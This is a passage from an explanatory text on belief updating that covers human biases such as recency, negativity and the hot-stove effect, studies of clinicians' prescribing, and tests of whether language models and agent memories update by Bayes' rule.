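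Augenblick and colleagues tested 500 people online. Each person knew that a computer had picked one of two equally likely decks, saw the suit of one card, and stated the probability of each deck. The correct answer ranged from 50.5% to about 95%, in 16 steps. If *S* is the true strength of the signal, measured as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, people on average treated it as having strength

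Ŝ = 0.88 × S^0.76

The formula gives the following answers.

| Correct answer | Answer from the fitted formula |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

People gave the weakest signals about twice as much weight as they should have, and gave too little weight to any signal stronger than 64%. A single value of *c* can't describe this pattern, because the weight falls as the evidence gets stronger.

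To explain the formula, Augenblick and colleagues suppose that people perceive the strength of a signal with some noise, on a logarithmic scale, and so adjust their estimate towards the typical strength. The exponent is σ²/(σ² + η²), where σ² is the variance people expect in signal strength and η² is the variance of the noise in their perception. An exponent of 0.76 means that the noise variance is about a third of the expected variance. In this model people apply Bayes' rule to their noisy perception of the evidence. People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in both directions, as did people with more practice at the task.

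Outside the laboratory, an observer rarely knows what the correct posterior was. Augenblick and colleagues instead use a property of any Bayesian's beliefs. Their expected movement, which is the expected sum of squared changes in belief, equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is belief × (1 − belief). Suppose someone starts at 50%, sees a signal that is right 80% of the time, and later learns the truth. Their uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero. If they correctly move to 80% or 20% after the signal, their expected movement is also 0.25. If they move to 90% or 10%, it is 0.33, and if they move only to 70% or 30%, it is 0.21.

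The test needs only the beliefs, and Augenblick and colleagues applied it to prices from more than 20,000 sporting events and to options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the result was far off and each day's news was less informative. They tended to move too little close to the result, when news was more informative. Prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, so this evidence is less direct than the card experiment, but it comes from experienced people with real money at stake. Augenblick and colleagues later found the same pattern in an experiment in a more natural setting.

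### Cognitive uncertainty

People often know that their answers are rough. In Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), 500 people solved bookbag problems with priors between 1% and 99%, bags that were 65%, 75% or 90% one colour, and samples of one, three or five balls. After each answer, they said how likely it was that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of theirs. Enke and Graeber call the probability that it didn't cognitive uncertainty. This is the person's uncertainty about their own reasoning, whereas a posterior expresses uncertainty about the bag.

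More uncertain people gave answers closer to 50%. When cognitive uncertainty rose from zero to 50%, the weight on the prior fell from 0.69 to 0.43 and the weight on the evidence fell from 0.37 to about 0.27. When Enke and Graeber made the problems harder, for instance by writing the numbers as calculations, people became less certain and their answers moved closer to 50%. The same person should therefore look more or less biased depending on how hard the problem is to read.

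Enke and Graeber explain these results with a model in which a person works out a noisy answer and then mixes it with a default, such as 50%. They conclude that conservatism and base-rate neglect both arise at least partly from this process. The qualification matters because people who reported no uncertainty still had coefficients well below 1. Some of them may have made errors without noticing.

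A default of 50% also has trouble explaining the overreaction to weak signals that Augenblick and colleagues found. With an even prior and a correct answer of 55%, it predicts an average answer between 50% and 55%. The researchers also gave people problems in which one deck's share of a suit was close to half and the other's was not. The near-half shares did not distort people's answers, which suggests that people misjudge the strength of the signal as a whole rather than the separate percentages.

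### Where people come close

People do much better in some tasks that involve no stated probabilities. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people reach for a target without seeing their finger, while a cursor represented its position. On each trial the researchers shifted the cursor sideways by a random amount, with an average of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. People glimpsed the cursor halfway through the movement, sometimes clearly and sometimes as a blur. A Bayesian would combine the glimpse with the average shift, relying more on the average when the glimpse was blurred. If the glimpse suggested a shift of 2 cm and its error also had a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the best estimate would be 1.5 cm, halfway between the glimpse and the average. After many practice trials, people's corrections changed with the blur much as this calculation requires.

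Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum found something similar in everyday predictions in 2006. They asked people to predict, for example, a film's total takings from its takings so far, or a man's lifespan from his current age. The right way to extrapolate depends on the quantity. A film that has already earned a lot will probably earn a lot more, whereas lifespans cluster around a typical age. For most questions, the median answer was close to the Bayesian prediction based on real records.

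However, median answers can make individuals look more Bayesian than they are. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that a crowd could produce medians like these even if each member remembered only a couple of relevant examples. The reaching task avoids that problem because each person made many movements. It shows that people weigh two sources of information sensibly after long practice with feedback, but they could do that with a learned rule for correcting their hand movements, without storing a whole posterior.

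The bookbag results probably differ from the other two partly because of how people got the prior. They learned it from hundreds of trials in the reaching task and from ordinary life for lifespans, but in the bookbag task they read it as a number and had to do arithmetic with it.

### A few samples and limited effort

Some researchers think that people approximate the posterior by imagining a few cases. To judge how likely rain is, someone might recall five similar days and count the wet ones. Because five is a small sample, they might then use a mild prior to pull the result towards 50%. With the same uniform prior that the clinician used, the highest possible answer from five samples is 6/7, or 86%. That would fit the 80% to 90% answers that Edwards recorded when the correct answer was above 99.9%.

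Someone who updates exactly should give the same answer when they face the same problem twice. A sampler's answers should vary, and the average of two attempts should tend to be more accurate than either one. Enke and Graeber found that people's answers to repeated problems varied, and varied more when cognitive uncertainty was high. But this simple sampler, like a default of 50%, underreacts to weak signals, while people overreact to them. When the correct answer is 55%, the sampler's average answer is 53.6%.

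Resource-rational accounts add that people take so few samples because they weigh accuracy against effort. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a new treatment is better than the old one. A clinician who works this out exactly will choose the better treatment 70% of the time, and one who tosses a coin will do so 50% of the time. Following a single sample from the posterior gives 58%, following the majority of three gives 61%, and following the majority of five gives 63%. The first sample raises accuracy by eight percentage points and the next two together add only about three, so it can make sense to stop early. An agent using Thompson sampling also follows a single sample, so an observer could mistake limited effort for deliberate exploration.

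If effort is the explanation, higher stakes should bring people closer to Bayes' rule, whereas an exact Bayesian would answer the same way at any stakes. The pooled estimates give mixed support. In experiments that paid for accuracy, people put more weight on the evidence (0.38, compared with 0.20 overall) but less on the prior (0.43, compared with 0.60). These figures come from different sets of experiments, so payment may not have caused either difference.

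### What changes with the task

Whether people react too much or too little to new information depends partly on what the experimenter asks. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them two kinds of question. People underreacted when they judged which hidden state had produced the signals, and overreacted when they forecast the next outcome. An exact Bayesian would derive the forecast from the belief about the state, so the two answers would be consistent.

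Recent experiments have also found both underreaction and overreaction. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people judged how accurate an AI system was at tasks such as correcting grammar and planning travel, and revised their estimates as they watched it succeed and fail. Across 3,430 updates, they moved in the right direction by about half as much as Bayes' rule required. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) found overreaction to informative signals, both in urn problems and in versions told as stories. Its measure of reaction strength, which equals 1 for a Bayesian, averaged 2.1 for the urns in one large group of participants, and 3.3 and 1.7 for two versions of the story.

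Two other papers try to predict from features of the task whether people overreact or underreact. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, argue that people simplify a problem by focusing on whatever stands out, and then process the simplified version imprecisely. Their model predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes that people start from the signal strength they are used to and adjust only partly for the features of the current problem.

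Some apparent bias may come from the experimenter's choice of reference model. Edwards remarked that people behaved as though they did not believe what they had been told about the bags. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models an agent that gives some credence to a different account of the signals. If the agent suspects that the signals are uninformative, it will underreact to surprises in every experiment. No alternative account would make it overreact to surprises in every experiment, so distrust explains conservatism more easily than overreaction. The distrust would also have to be strong, because a student who treated a 70-30 bag as 55-45 would need to think that each draw had a 75% chance of being uninformative.

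In most of these tasks people revise their beliefs in the right direction, but their answers differ too little between strong and weak evidence or between large and small samples. The size and even the sign of the error change with the task, so it is risky to measure *c* in one setting and use it in another. Suppose the clinician's new treatment works either 65% or 45% of the time, with equal probability. One recovery raises the probability of the higher rate only to 59%, in the range where Augenblick and colleagues found slight overreaction. A published trial with hundreds of patients would be far stronger evidence, and the clinician would probably underreact to it. An observer who estimated *c* from the clinician's responses to single patients would then expect the trial to change the clinician's mind more than it does.

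## How recency and negativity enter an update rule

Suppose the clinician sees four recoveries and then two failures with the new treatment, and gives the seventh patient the old one. The reference model is the Bayesian from the first section, who assumes a fixed success rate and starts with a uniform prior. This Bayesian would estimate the new treatment's success rate at 0.625 and choose the old treatment only 18% of the time under the softmax rule used earlier, so an observer might suspect a bias. Because the failures were also the most recent outcomes, a clinician who gives extra weight to recent outcomes and one who gives extra weight to failures would both rate the new treatment lower than the Bayesian does. To tell them apart, the observer needs to write each bias as an update rule and find a case where the two rules disagree.

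### Recency as a fixed learning rate

The delta rule moves an estimate *Q* a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome *y*, which is 1 for a recovery and 0 for a failure:

Q ← Q + α(y − Q)

The fraction α is the learning rate, and y − Q is the prediction error. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting estimate of 0.5, the four recoveries raise the clinician's estimate to 0.65, 0.755, 0.829 and 0.880. The two failures then lower it to 0.616 and 0.431.

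A Bayesian's estimate also moves part of the way towards each outcome, but by a shrinking fraction. Starting from a uniform prior, the first outcome moves it a third of the way, the second a quarter and the sixth an eighth. Because the steps shrink in this way, all six outcomes end up with the same weight. Under the delta rule they don't shrink, and the outcome *k* steps before the latest has a weight of

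α(1 − α)ᵏ

| | Weight under the delta rule | Weight for a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth patient (failure) | 0.300 | 0.125 |
| Fifth patient (failure) | 0.210 | 0.125 |
| Fourth patient (recovery) | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Third patient (recovery) | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| Second patient (recovery) | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| First patient (recovery) | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| Starting estimate of 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.250 |

The two failures make up a third of the outcomes but get just over half the total weight. Favouring recent patients is a bias only if the success rate is fixed, because Bayes' rule also favours them when the rate drifts.

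### Negativity as double counting

The simplest way to model negativity bias is to keep the Bayesian's tally but add two to the failure count for every failure. Starting from (1, 1), four recoveries and two failures then give counts of (5, 5) and an estimate of 0.5.

Both biased clinicians now rate the new treatment below the old one's 0.55. With the inverse temperature still at 20, the first would choose the new treatment for the seventh patient 9% of the time and the second 27% of the time, so seeing the old treatment chosen once would do little to show which clinician made the choice.

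Putting the two failures first makes the two rules give different estimates. The delta rule's estimate falls to 0.245 and then rises to 0.819, while double counting still gives 0.5. The clinician who follows the delta rule would now choose the new treatment more than 99% of the time, and the one who double counts would still choose it only 27% of the time. A clinician who could choose freely would seldom continue the new treatment after two failures in a row, so an experimenter running this test would do better to show the clinician a colleague's six cases in a set order.

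The biases also differ in the long run. Suppose that the new treatment really works 70% of the time and every patient gets it. The delta rule is right on average, but its estimate never settles, because the latest outcome always has a weight of 0.3. It keeps moving around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and more than a fifth of the time it is below 0.55. Double counting does settle, but on the wrong value. If *p* is the true success rate, the estimate approaches

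p / (p + 2(1 − p))

which is 0.538 when *p* is 0.7. More patients make this clinician surer of the wrong answer. The new treatment would have to work more than 71% of the time before the clinician came to prefer it to an old one that works 55% of the time.

### Separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes

A common way to combine the two biases is a delta rule with two learning rates, α⁺ for outcomes better than the estimate and α⁻ for outcomes worse than it:

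Q ← Q + α⁺(y − Q) if y > Q
Q ← Q + α⁻(y − Q) if y < Q

In the long run, the estimate fluctuates around pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻). If α⁻ is twice α⁺, this value is 0.538, the same as with double counting, but the estimate keeps fluctuating as it does under the ordinary delta rule.

| Update rule | Recoveries first | Failures first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Delta rule, α = 0.3 | 0.431 | 0.819 |
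| Each failure counted twice | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| α⁺ = 0.15, α⁻ = 0.30 | 0.362 | 0.606 |
| α⁺ = 0.30, α⁻ = 0.15 | 0.636 | 0.847 |

The last row describes a clinician who learns twice as fast from recoveries as from failures. When the recoveries come first, this clinician ends at 0.636, close to the Bayesian's 0.625, because the failures are more recent, which nearly offsets their lower weight. An observer who saw only that sequence could easily mistake the clinician for a Bayesian.

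Psychologists had a similar rule before they fitted learning rates to choices in this way. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, in which a person starts from their current belief *B* and adjusts it for each new piece of evidence. For a belief between 0 and 1 and evidence of strength *s*, also between 0 and 1, one version of the model is:

B ← B + b s (1 − B) for favourable evidence
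B ← B − a s B for unfavourable evidence

Here *a* and *b* are the person's sensitivity to unfavourable and favourable evidence. When every piece of evidence has full strength, this is exactly the delta rule with two learning rates. The adjustment depends on how far the belief can still move, so bad news lowers a high belief more than a low one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

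The contrast effect produces recency in this model. *Dwelling on the bad* (Burns, Pothos and White, 2025) explains that a favourable argument raises an already good impression only a little, but has more effect if an unfavourable argument has lowered that impression first. For one favourable and one unfavourable item, the final belief is higher when the favourable item comes second, and the difference is *ab* times the product of the two strengths, regardless of the starting belief. If all the evidence points the same way, order makes no difference.

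A 1993 test of the model, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, found recency when the evidence conflicted. As the formula implies, the effect was larger when the two items were further apart in value. It persisted after participants had training to help them understand the task.

Beyond these two lines, the full model allows for people who wait until they have seen all the evidence before they judge, and it can predict that early evidence counts for more in some conditions. It also compares evidence with a reference point, which need not be neutral. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant in which a favourable argument lowers the listener's belief if it is weaker than their minimum standard. An observer who assumed that favourable evidence can only raise an estimate would misjudge what this listener believes.

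### How strong is recency in people?

Much of the evidence on recency comes from experiments in which people learn about gambles by trying them. People see two buttons on a screen, each paying a random amount from its own set. In one set-up, they press the buttons as often as they like and then make a single choice that counts. In others, every press counts, and they see either the payoff from the button they pressed or the payoffs from both.

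Hertwig and Erev (2009) review these experiments in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* and define recency as giving late observations more than 1/*n* of the weight, where *n* is the number of observations. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues originally found, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, that people's choices depended more on the later part of their samples. Hertwig and Erev report that three later studies found little or no such effect, so citing their review without mentioning those studies would overstate its support for recency.

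In the free-sampling set-up, recency can also appear when people weight all draws equally. If people stop sampling when the last few draws seem decisive, those draws will tend to agree with the final choice. Recency does in fact depend on whether people can choose when to stop.

The recency effect also depends on how an experimenter measures beliefs. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that people's choices showed ordinary recency while their stated estimates showed the reverse. A person might act as though a recent event were more likely to happen again, yet say it is less likely. An observer who infers beliefs from actions would recover only the belief implied by the person's choices.

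Hertwig and Erev further support the idea that people rely on small samples. In all the leading models of learning from experience in a competition to predict such choices, people recall about five past outcomes for each option. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 has a similar effect, because its estimates are about as noisy as an average of six outcomes. But unlike the delta rule, recalling five past cases at random produces no recency bias on average, since an old case is as likely to come to mind as a new one.

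A clearer case of recency comes from Fudenberg and Peysakhovich (2016), in *Recency, Records, and Recaps*. Participants made 30 bids for objects whose value to the seller was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The seller, a computer, accepted any bid at or above that value, and the object was worth 3 points more to the buyer than to the seller. A bid of *b* succeeds with probability b/10, and the objects it wins are worth b/2 to the seller on average, so the expected profit is

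(b/10) × (3 − b/2)

which is highest at a bid of 3. In the last ten rounds the average bid was 5.15, and participants earned only about a tenth of what the best bid would have earned. Extreme recency predicts bids of this size. If the next object were sure to have the same value as the last one, the best bid would equal that value, and the values average 5.

In a second experiment, participants learned the object's value whether or not they won it. A very high or very low value changed the next bid but had no detectable effect on the one after that. Fudenberg and Peysakhovich found that bids in the last ten rounds were best predicted using only the previous round. They controlled for each person's average bid, so older experience could still have shaped that average. Bids also responded less to the last outcome than extreme recency would require. A delta rule with a high learning rate therefore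 describes the average bids better than it describes how much any one person changes their mind.

The third experiment tested whether people simply forget. All participants bid in the 3-point version, and two groups faced ten sellers at once each round. One of these groups saw the details of all ten transactions, while the other saw only the average profit and the average value of what they had bought. The detailed records did not help. People who saw them bid 5.22 on average in the last ten rounds, compared with 5.02 for people facing one seller. People who saw only the averages bid less, at 4.02. The people with full records had the information in front of them, so Fudenberg and Peysakhovich conclude that the difficulty lies partly in summarising it. An observer may therefore need to assign the same person a different learning rate when the feedback comes in a different form.

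Outside the laboratory, recency can be much more gradual. In 2011 Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel compared American households' investments with the stock returns that their members had lived through. People who had experienced low returns were less likely to own shares and more pessimistic about future returns. Malmendier and Nagel gave the return from *k* years ago a weight proportional to

(age − k)^λ

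and estimated λ from the data. They found that recent years mattered more, but that returns from decades earlier still had an effect. With λ set to 1 for illustration, a 50-year-old would give last year's return a weight of 4% and the return from 25 years ago a weight of 2%. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 and one update a year would give the older return less than 0.01%. A learning rate of 0.04 would come much closer, with weights of 4% and 1.5% for the two years. An observer who carried over a high rate from a laboratory task would therefore miss the influence of distant years.

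These investors also gave little or no weight to returns from before they were born, although the figures were available. This suggests that people learn more from what happens to them than from what they read about, which is different from recency in the delta rule's sense.

### A recency bias that becomes harmless

An agent with a recency bias can still do well eventually if the bias stays small compared with everything else it remembers. Melo (2025) proves this in *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems* for an agent that sees every option's payoff in each round. The agent keeps a running total of each option's payoffs, adds that option's average payoff from the last *S* rounds, and chooses with a smoothed rule such as softmax. Melo measures performance by regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by choosing the single best option in every round.

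If no payoff changes by more than *B* from one round to the next, the total regret after *T* rounds of a softmax agent with *N* options is at most

S B √(2 T ln N)

This grows more slowly than *T*, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose there are two treatments, each outcome is 0 or 1, and the agent gives extra weight to the last five outcomes. The average regret per patient is then at most 0.59 after 100 patients, which guarantees very little, and at most 0.06 after 10,000.

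The result depends on how recency enters the update rule. The extra term for recency can never exceed the largest single payoff, while a treatment's lead in the running total can keep growing, so the term eventually matters only when the options are nearly tied. Under a delta rule, the weight on the latest outcome never shrinks, so the theorem doesn't justify how the clinician who ends at 0.431 updates. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees what the untried treatment would have done, which clinicians rarely can.

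### Clinicians after a bad outcome

Real clinicians change what they do after things go wrong. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) studied physicians in Ontario who treated patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. For each physician whose patient was admitted to hospital with a major bleed while on warfarin, the researchers compared a similar patient treated before the bleed with one treated after it. The odds of a warfarin prescription were about a fifth lower afterwards (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). A physician who had prescribed warfarin to half of such patients would then prescribe it to 44%.

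Large trials had already measured warfarin's benefits and risks, so one more bleed should hardly have changed a well-informed physician's estimate. A fall of this size looks like an overreaction, though the interval extends to no change.

A general negativity bias doesn't explain the other half of the study. Some physicians had a patient who suffered a stroke while not taking warfarin. This bad outcome should have made warfarin look better, but Choudhry and colleagues found no clear change in prescribing. The physicians seem to have reacted to harm from treating but not to harm from leaving a patient untreated. In terms of the perceived treatment effect, they updated their view of outcomes with treatment more than their view of outcomes without it. To represent this, the observer would need separate weights for failures of the treatment and failures without it, rather than a single weight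 on all failures.

Manasvini Singh's 2021 study, described in The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, used records of more than 86,000 deliveries over 21 years at two hospitals. After a complication in a vaginal delivery, physicians were more likely to deliver the next patient's baby by caesarean, and after a complicated caesarean they were more likely to choose a vaginal delivery. The effect was small, with a complicated caesarean making a vaginal delivery 3.4% more likely for the next patient.

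This result is good evidence of recency, because a Bayesian with hundreds of past deliveries would barely react to one more. It is much weaker evidence of negativity, because a delta rule with equal learning rates for successes and failures also predicts a shift away from whatever has just failed. A test for negativity would have to compare the shift after a complication with the shift after a success, and adjust for successes being far more common and so less surprising.

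Burns and colleagues made this kind of comparison in the laboratory, reanalysing three published studies and running two new experiments in which people judged pairs of items, one positive and one negative. They compared ratings of an item that followed its opposite with ratings of the same item alone. A negative item changed the rating of a positive item after it more than a positive item changed the rating of a negative one. This held both when people combined the two items and when they judged only the second. Most of these judgments had no consequences for the person making them, so the results may not carry over to people learning from their own choices.

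### Rare bad events

The main finding of Hertwig and Erev's review is that people who learn from experience behave as though rare events matter less than their probabilities warrant. This applies to rare disasters as much as to rare windfalls. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, sums up the attitude to unlikely outcomes as "it won't happen to me". The review doesn't support a general negativity bias, although researchers sometimes cite it for negativity as well as recency.

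People underweight rare events partly because their samples are small. Participants who could sample freely typically drew between 11 and 19 times in total. If a treatment has a serious side effect in 5% of patients, a clinician who treats 15 of them has a 46% chance of never seeing it. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because people also underweighted rare events after a hundred rounds in which they saw the payoffs from both options.

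Recency can produce both this neglect and the occasional strong reaction. Under a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3, one case of the side effect adds 0.3 to the clinician's estimate of how often it happens. The estimate then falls by 30% with every patient who doesn't have it, and by the seventh such patient that case contributes less than the true rate of 5%. The clinician therefore underestimates the risk nearly three quarters of the time and greatly overestimates it just after a bad case. Hertwig and Erev describe the same pattern in everyday precautions, where people worry too little while nothing goes wrong and too much when something does. They suggest that this is why many doctors don't wear gloves when they take blood.

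A study that covers only what people do right after a disaster will tend to find overreaction, even if those people neglect the same risk most of the time.

### Learning more from good outcomes

When psychologists fit two learning rates to people's choices, they often find the opposite of a negativity bias. In 2017 Germain Lefebvre and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between symbols that paid small sums with different probabilities. The model with two learning rates fitted their choices better than the ordinary delta rule, and on average people learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones.

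In a 2022 review of this research, Stefano Palminteri and Maël Lebreton argued that people give more weight to outcomes that confirm their choice, rather than to good outcomes in general. In some experiments, people also saw what the option they rejected would have paid. They learned more from good results than bad ones for the option they chose, but the reverse was true for the option they rejected. If the clinician learned this way, the learning rate would be high when the chosen treatment works or the rejected one fails, and low when the choice turns out badly.

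An asymmetry in favour of good news isn't universal either. *Belief updating*, an experiment on financial beliefs, found none. People's updates were close to Bayes' rule on average, but individuals differed widely.

The studies of clinicians differ greatly from those of symbols. A major bleed is rare, serious and possibly the physician's fault, whereas a missed payment of a few cents is none of these. A physician who stops prescribing warfarin may also be avoiding a painful experience without having changed their estimate of the risk. Neither set of findings shows that the bias always has the same sign, so an observer should allow either α⁺ or α⁻ to be larger.

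### Avoiding what once went badly

Even an agent that learns equally from good and bad outcomes can end up too pessimistic, because its beliefs affect what it sees next. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot-stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a stove again, even a cold one.

Suppose many Bayesian clinicians each try a new treatment that works 70% of the time, and go on using it only while their estimate is at least 0.55. The first patient doesn't recover for 30% of them, so their estimate falls to 0.333 and they stop. Another 21% see a recovery and then a failure, which leaves their estimate at 0.5, and they stop too. More than half have given up a better treatment after at most two patients, and they will see no further results from it that could correct their estimates. Clinicians who start with too good an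 impression keep using the treatment, so their estimates come down towards 0.7.

Every clinician in this example has updated correctly, but someone who surveyed their opinions would find that bad first impressions last and good ones fade, and might attribute this to a negativity bias. Hertwig and Erev note that people choose more cautiously when they see only the payoff of the option they chose than when they see the payoffs of both options, as the hot-stove effect would predict. The effect can occur even if the agent doesn't avoid the option completely. *The Hot Stove Effect* describes a milder case in which a bad impression makes the agent sample the option less, so the impression takes longer to correct.

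An observer who knows exactly which outcomes each clinician saw can avoid this mistake by modelling each update in turn. The mistake is more likely when the record is incomplete, or when the observer compares average opinion with the treatment's true success rate.

### Repeating past choices

Habit can look like the opposite bias. Many people tend to repeat their last choice whatever its outcome, and a researcher who fits a model without this tendency will mistake the repetition for learning.

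Imagine that the clinician has an estimate of 0.5 for each of two new treatments, uses a single learning rate of 0.3, and chooses by softmax with an inverse temperature of 4. After one success with the first treatment its estimate is 0.65, and after one failure it is 0.35. The difference between the two treatments is therefore 0.15 in one direction or the other, which softmax multiplies by 4 to get 0.6 or −0.6. Now add a habit of repeating the last choice, worth 0.3 on the same scale:

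| Outcome of the first choice | From learning | From habit | Total | Chance of repeating the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 71% |
| Failure | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 43% |

An observer who knew the inverse temperature but not the habit would divide the totals by 4 and infer that the estimate rose by 0.225 after the success and fell by 0.075 after the failure. That would give learning rates of 0.45 for good outcomes and 0.15 for bad ones. The clinician would appear to learn three times as fast from success as from failure, although the true rates are equal.

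Kentaro Katahira drew attention to this problem in 2018. As a remedy, Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tested a hybrid model with two learning rates and a tendency to repeat choices. In simulations where they knew which process had generated the choices, fitting the hybrid model correctly identified that process. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* fitted the same three kinds of model to the choices of people picking between avatars that reacted to them positively or negatively. It attributes people's pursuit of hard-to-please avatars to the tendency to repeat choices.

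Repetition probably doesn't account for the whole asymmetry. In 2023 Palminteri reanalysed nine experiments with a model that included gradual repetition. The estimated bias towards outcomes that confirmed a choice became smaller but remained above zero overall. Earlier estimates that left out repetition are therefore likely to be too large. An observer estimating how fast the clinician learns from failures also has to estimate the clinician's habits at the same time.

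## Whether trained networks and language models update by Bayes' rule

Researchers can examine a trained network far more closely than they can examine a person. They can replay the same history as often as they like, record the network's internal activity, and alter that activity to see whether its actions change. This lets them separate three claims that need not all be true together: that the network's outputs match the posterior, that its internal activity contains enough information to work out the posterior, and that its actions depend on that information.

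### Current language models

Whether a language model's stated probabilities match the posterior depends largely on whether it reasons in writing before it answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models in invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model a prior, the rules linking each kind of protein to experimental results, and the results so far. The model stated a probability for each kind and chose the next experiment. Filbry and colleagues compared the stated probabilities with the exact posterior, and the model's progress with that of a Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments.

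When five models had to answer immediately, the probability they gave to the true protein by the end was on average more than 30 percentage points below the Bayesian agent's. Three of the models could also reason first, and their answers then came very close to the exact posterior, with only occasional arithmetic errors. In a harder version of the task, no formula gives the posterior, so a model has to approximate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, did poorly until it could run code. It then wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

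As in the bookbag experiments, the prompt supplied everything needed for the calculation. The results show that these models can compute a posterior on request, but not that they carry one from case to case. Filbry and colleagues also asked models for probabilities of related events, to see whether the answers broke the basic rules of probability. A model would break them, for example, by giving a film a better chance of scoring at least 95% than at least 90%. When each question came in a separate conversation, most models broke the rules in more than half the cases. When the questions came in one conversation, one model broke them in only one case out of 30. The models could apply the rules to answers they could see, but they did not draw on one lasting set of beliefs across separate conversations.

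Language models that answer without written reasoning can update too little or too much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models up to 100 flips of a biased coin and read off the probability each gave to heads on the next flip. The correct estimate uses the clinician's formula, so 15 heads in 20 flips give 16/22, or 0.727. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. In a film-rating task, larger models were better at identifying which of four types a user belonged to, but this did not reliably improve their forecasts of that user's ratings. Fan and colleagues found a comparable gap between inference and forecasting in people.

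In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the larger models' stated probabilities correlated moderately with Bayesian ones, but still deviated from them when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating. The larger models could also follow other update rules when the prompt specified them, so an observer can't assume that a model has a single fixed update rule.

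Some apparent matches with Bayes' rule are also weak evidence that a model follows it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared the posteriors that GPT-4o and Claude stated with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. It reported that both models were accurate overall, despite significant deviations. But in one of its tasks, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite. An infinite ratio makes the posterior 100% whatever the prior, so these cases can't test whether a model weighs the prior correctly.

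### Agents that work over long tasks

An agent built on a language model often needs a separate memory for tasks that last many steps or sessions. Most such memories store conclusions. For example, if a software tool times out twice, the memory may record that the tool has failed. The agent then stops using the tool and never discovers that the fault was temporary, like the clinicians who gave up a good treatment after one bad result.

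Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, built a memory that keeps several possible conclusions, each with its own probability. A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports it with strength Δ, its probability *p* becomes

p ← min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

If a conclusion has probability 0.7, an observation that supports it with strength 0.5 raises the probability to 0.85, and a second observation of the same strength raises it to 0.925. If an observation supports a competing conclusion instead, the probability drops to 0.25. The agent sees all the stored alternatives when it retrieves the memory.

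With this memory, an agent completed 60% of tasks in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, compared with 54% with the best competing memory and 22% with none. When Liao and colleagues made their system store single conclusions, it completed 29%.

The stored numbers are not posteriors. One contradictory observation affects a conclusion equally whether ten observations support it or only one, which is an extreme form of recency bias. The probabilities of competing conclusions can also add up to more than one. Liao and colleagues describe the numbers as confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities. The improvement therefore supports keeping alternatives open, but it doesn't show that the agent needs Bayes' rule.

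Other designs differ in whether an observer can read the memory. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains agents to write their beliefs as text with stated probabilities. *Beyond Memory* (2026) adds checks on whether written beliefs are consistent, and reports success rates on ALFWorld up to 23% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative. *LAMB* (2026) instead keeps a fixed-size set of learned numbers, which saves the work of writing but means an observer cannot read the memory directly.

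### Why training pushes towards the posterior

A network can learn to behave as though it used Bayes' rule without anyone programming the rule into it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives the argument for the case of prediction.

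Suppose we train a network on a large number of imaginary treatments. For each one, we clear the network's memory, draw a success rate θ at random from a prior P(θ), and generate a series of outcomes. The network predicts each outcome from the earlier ones, and we adjust its weights to reduce the log loss:

L = −Σₙ log π(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

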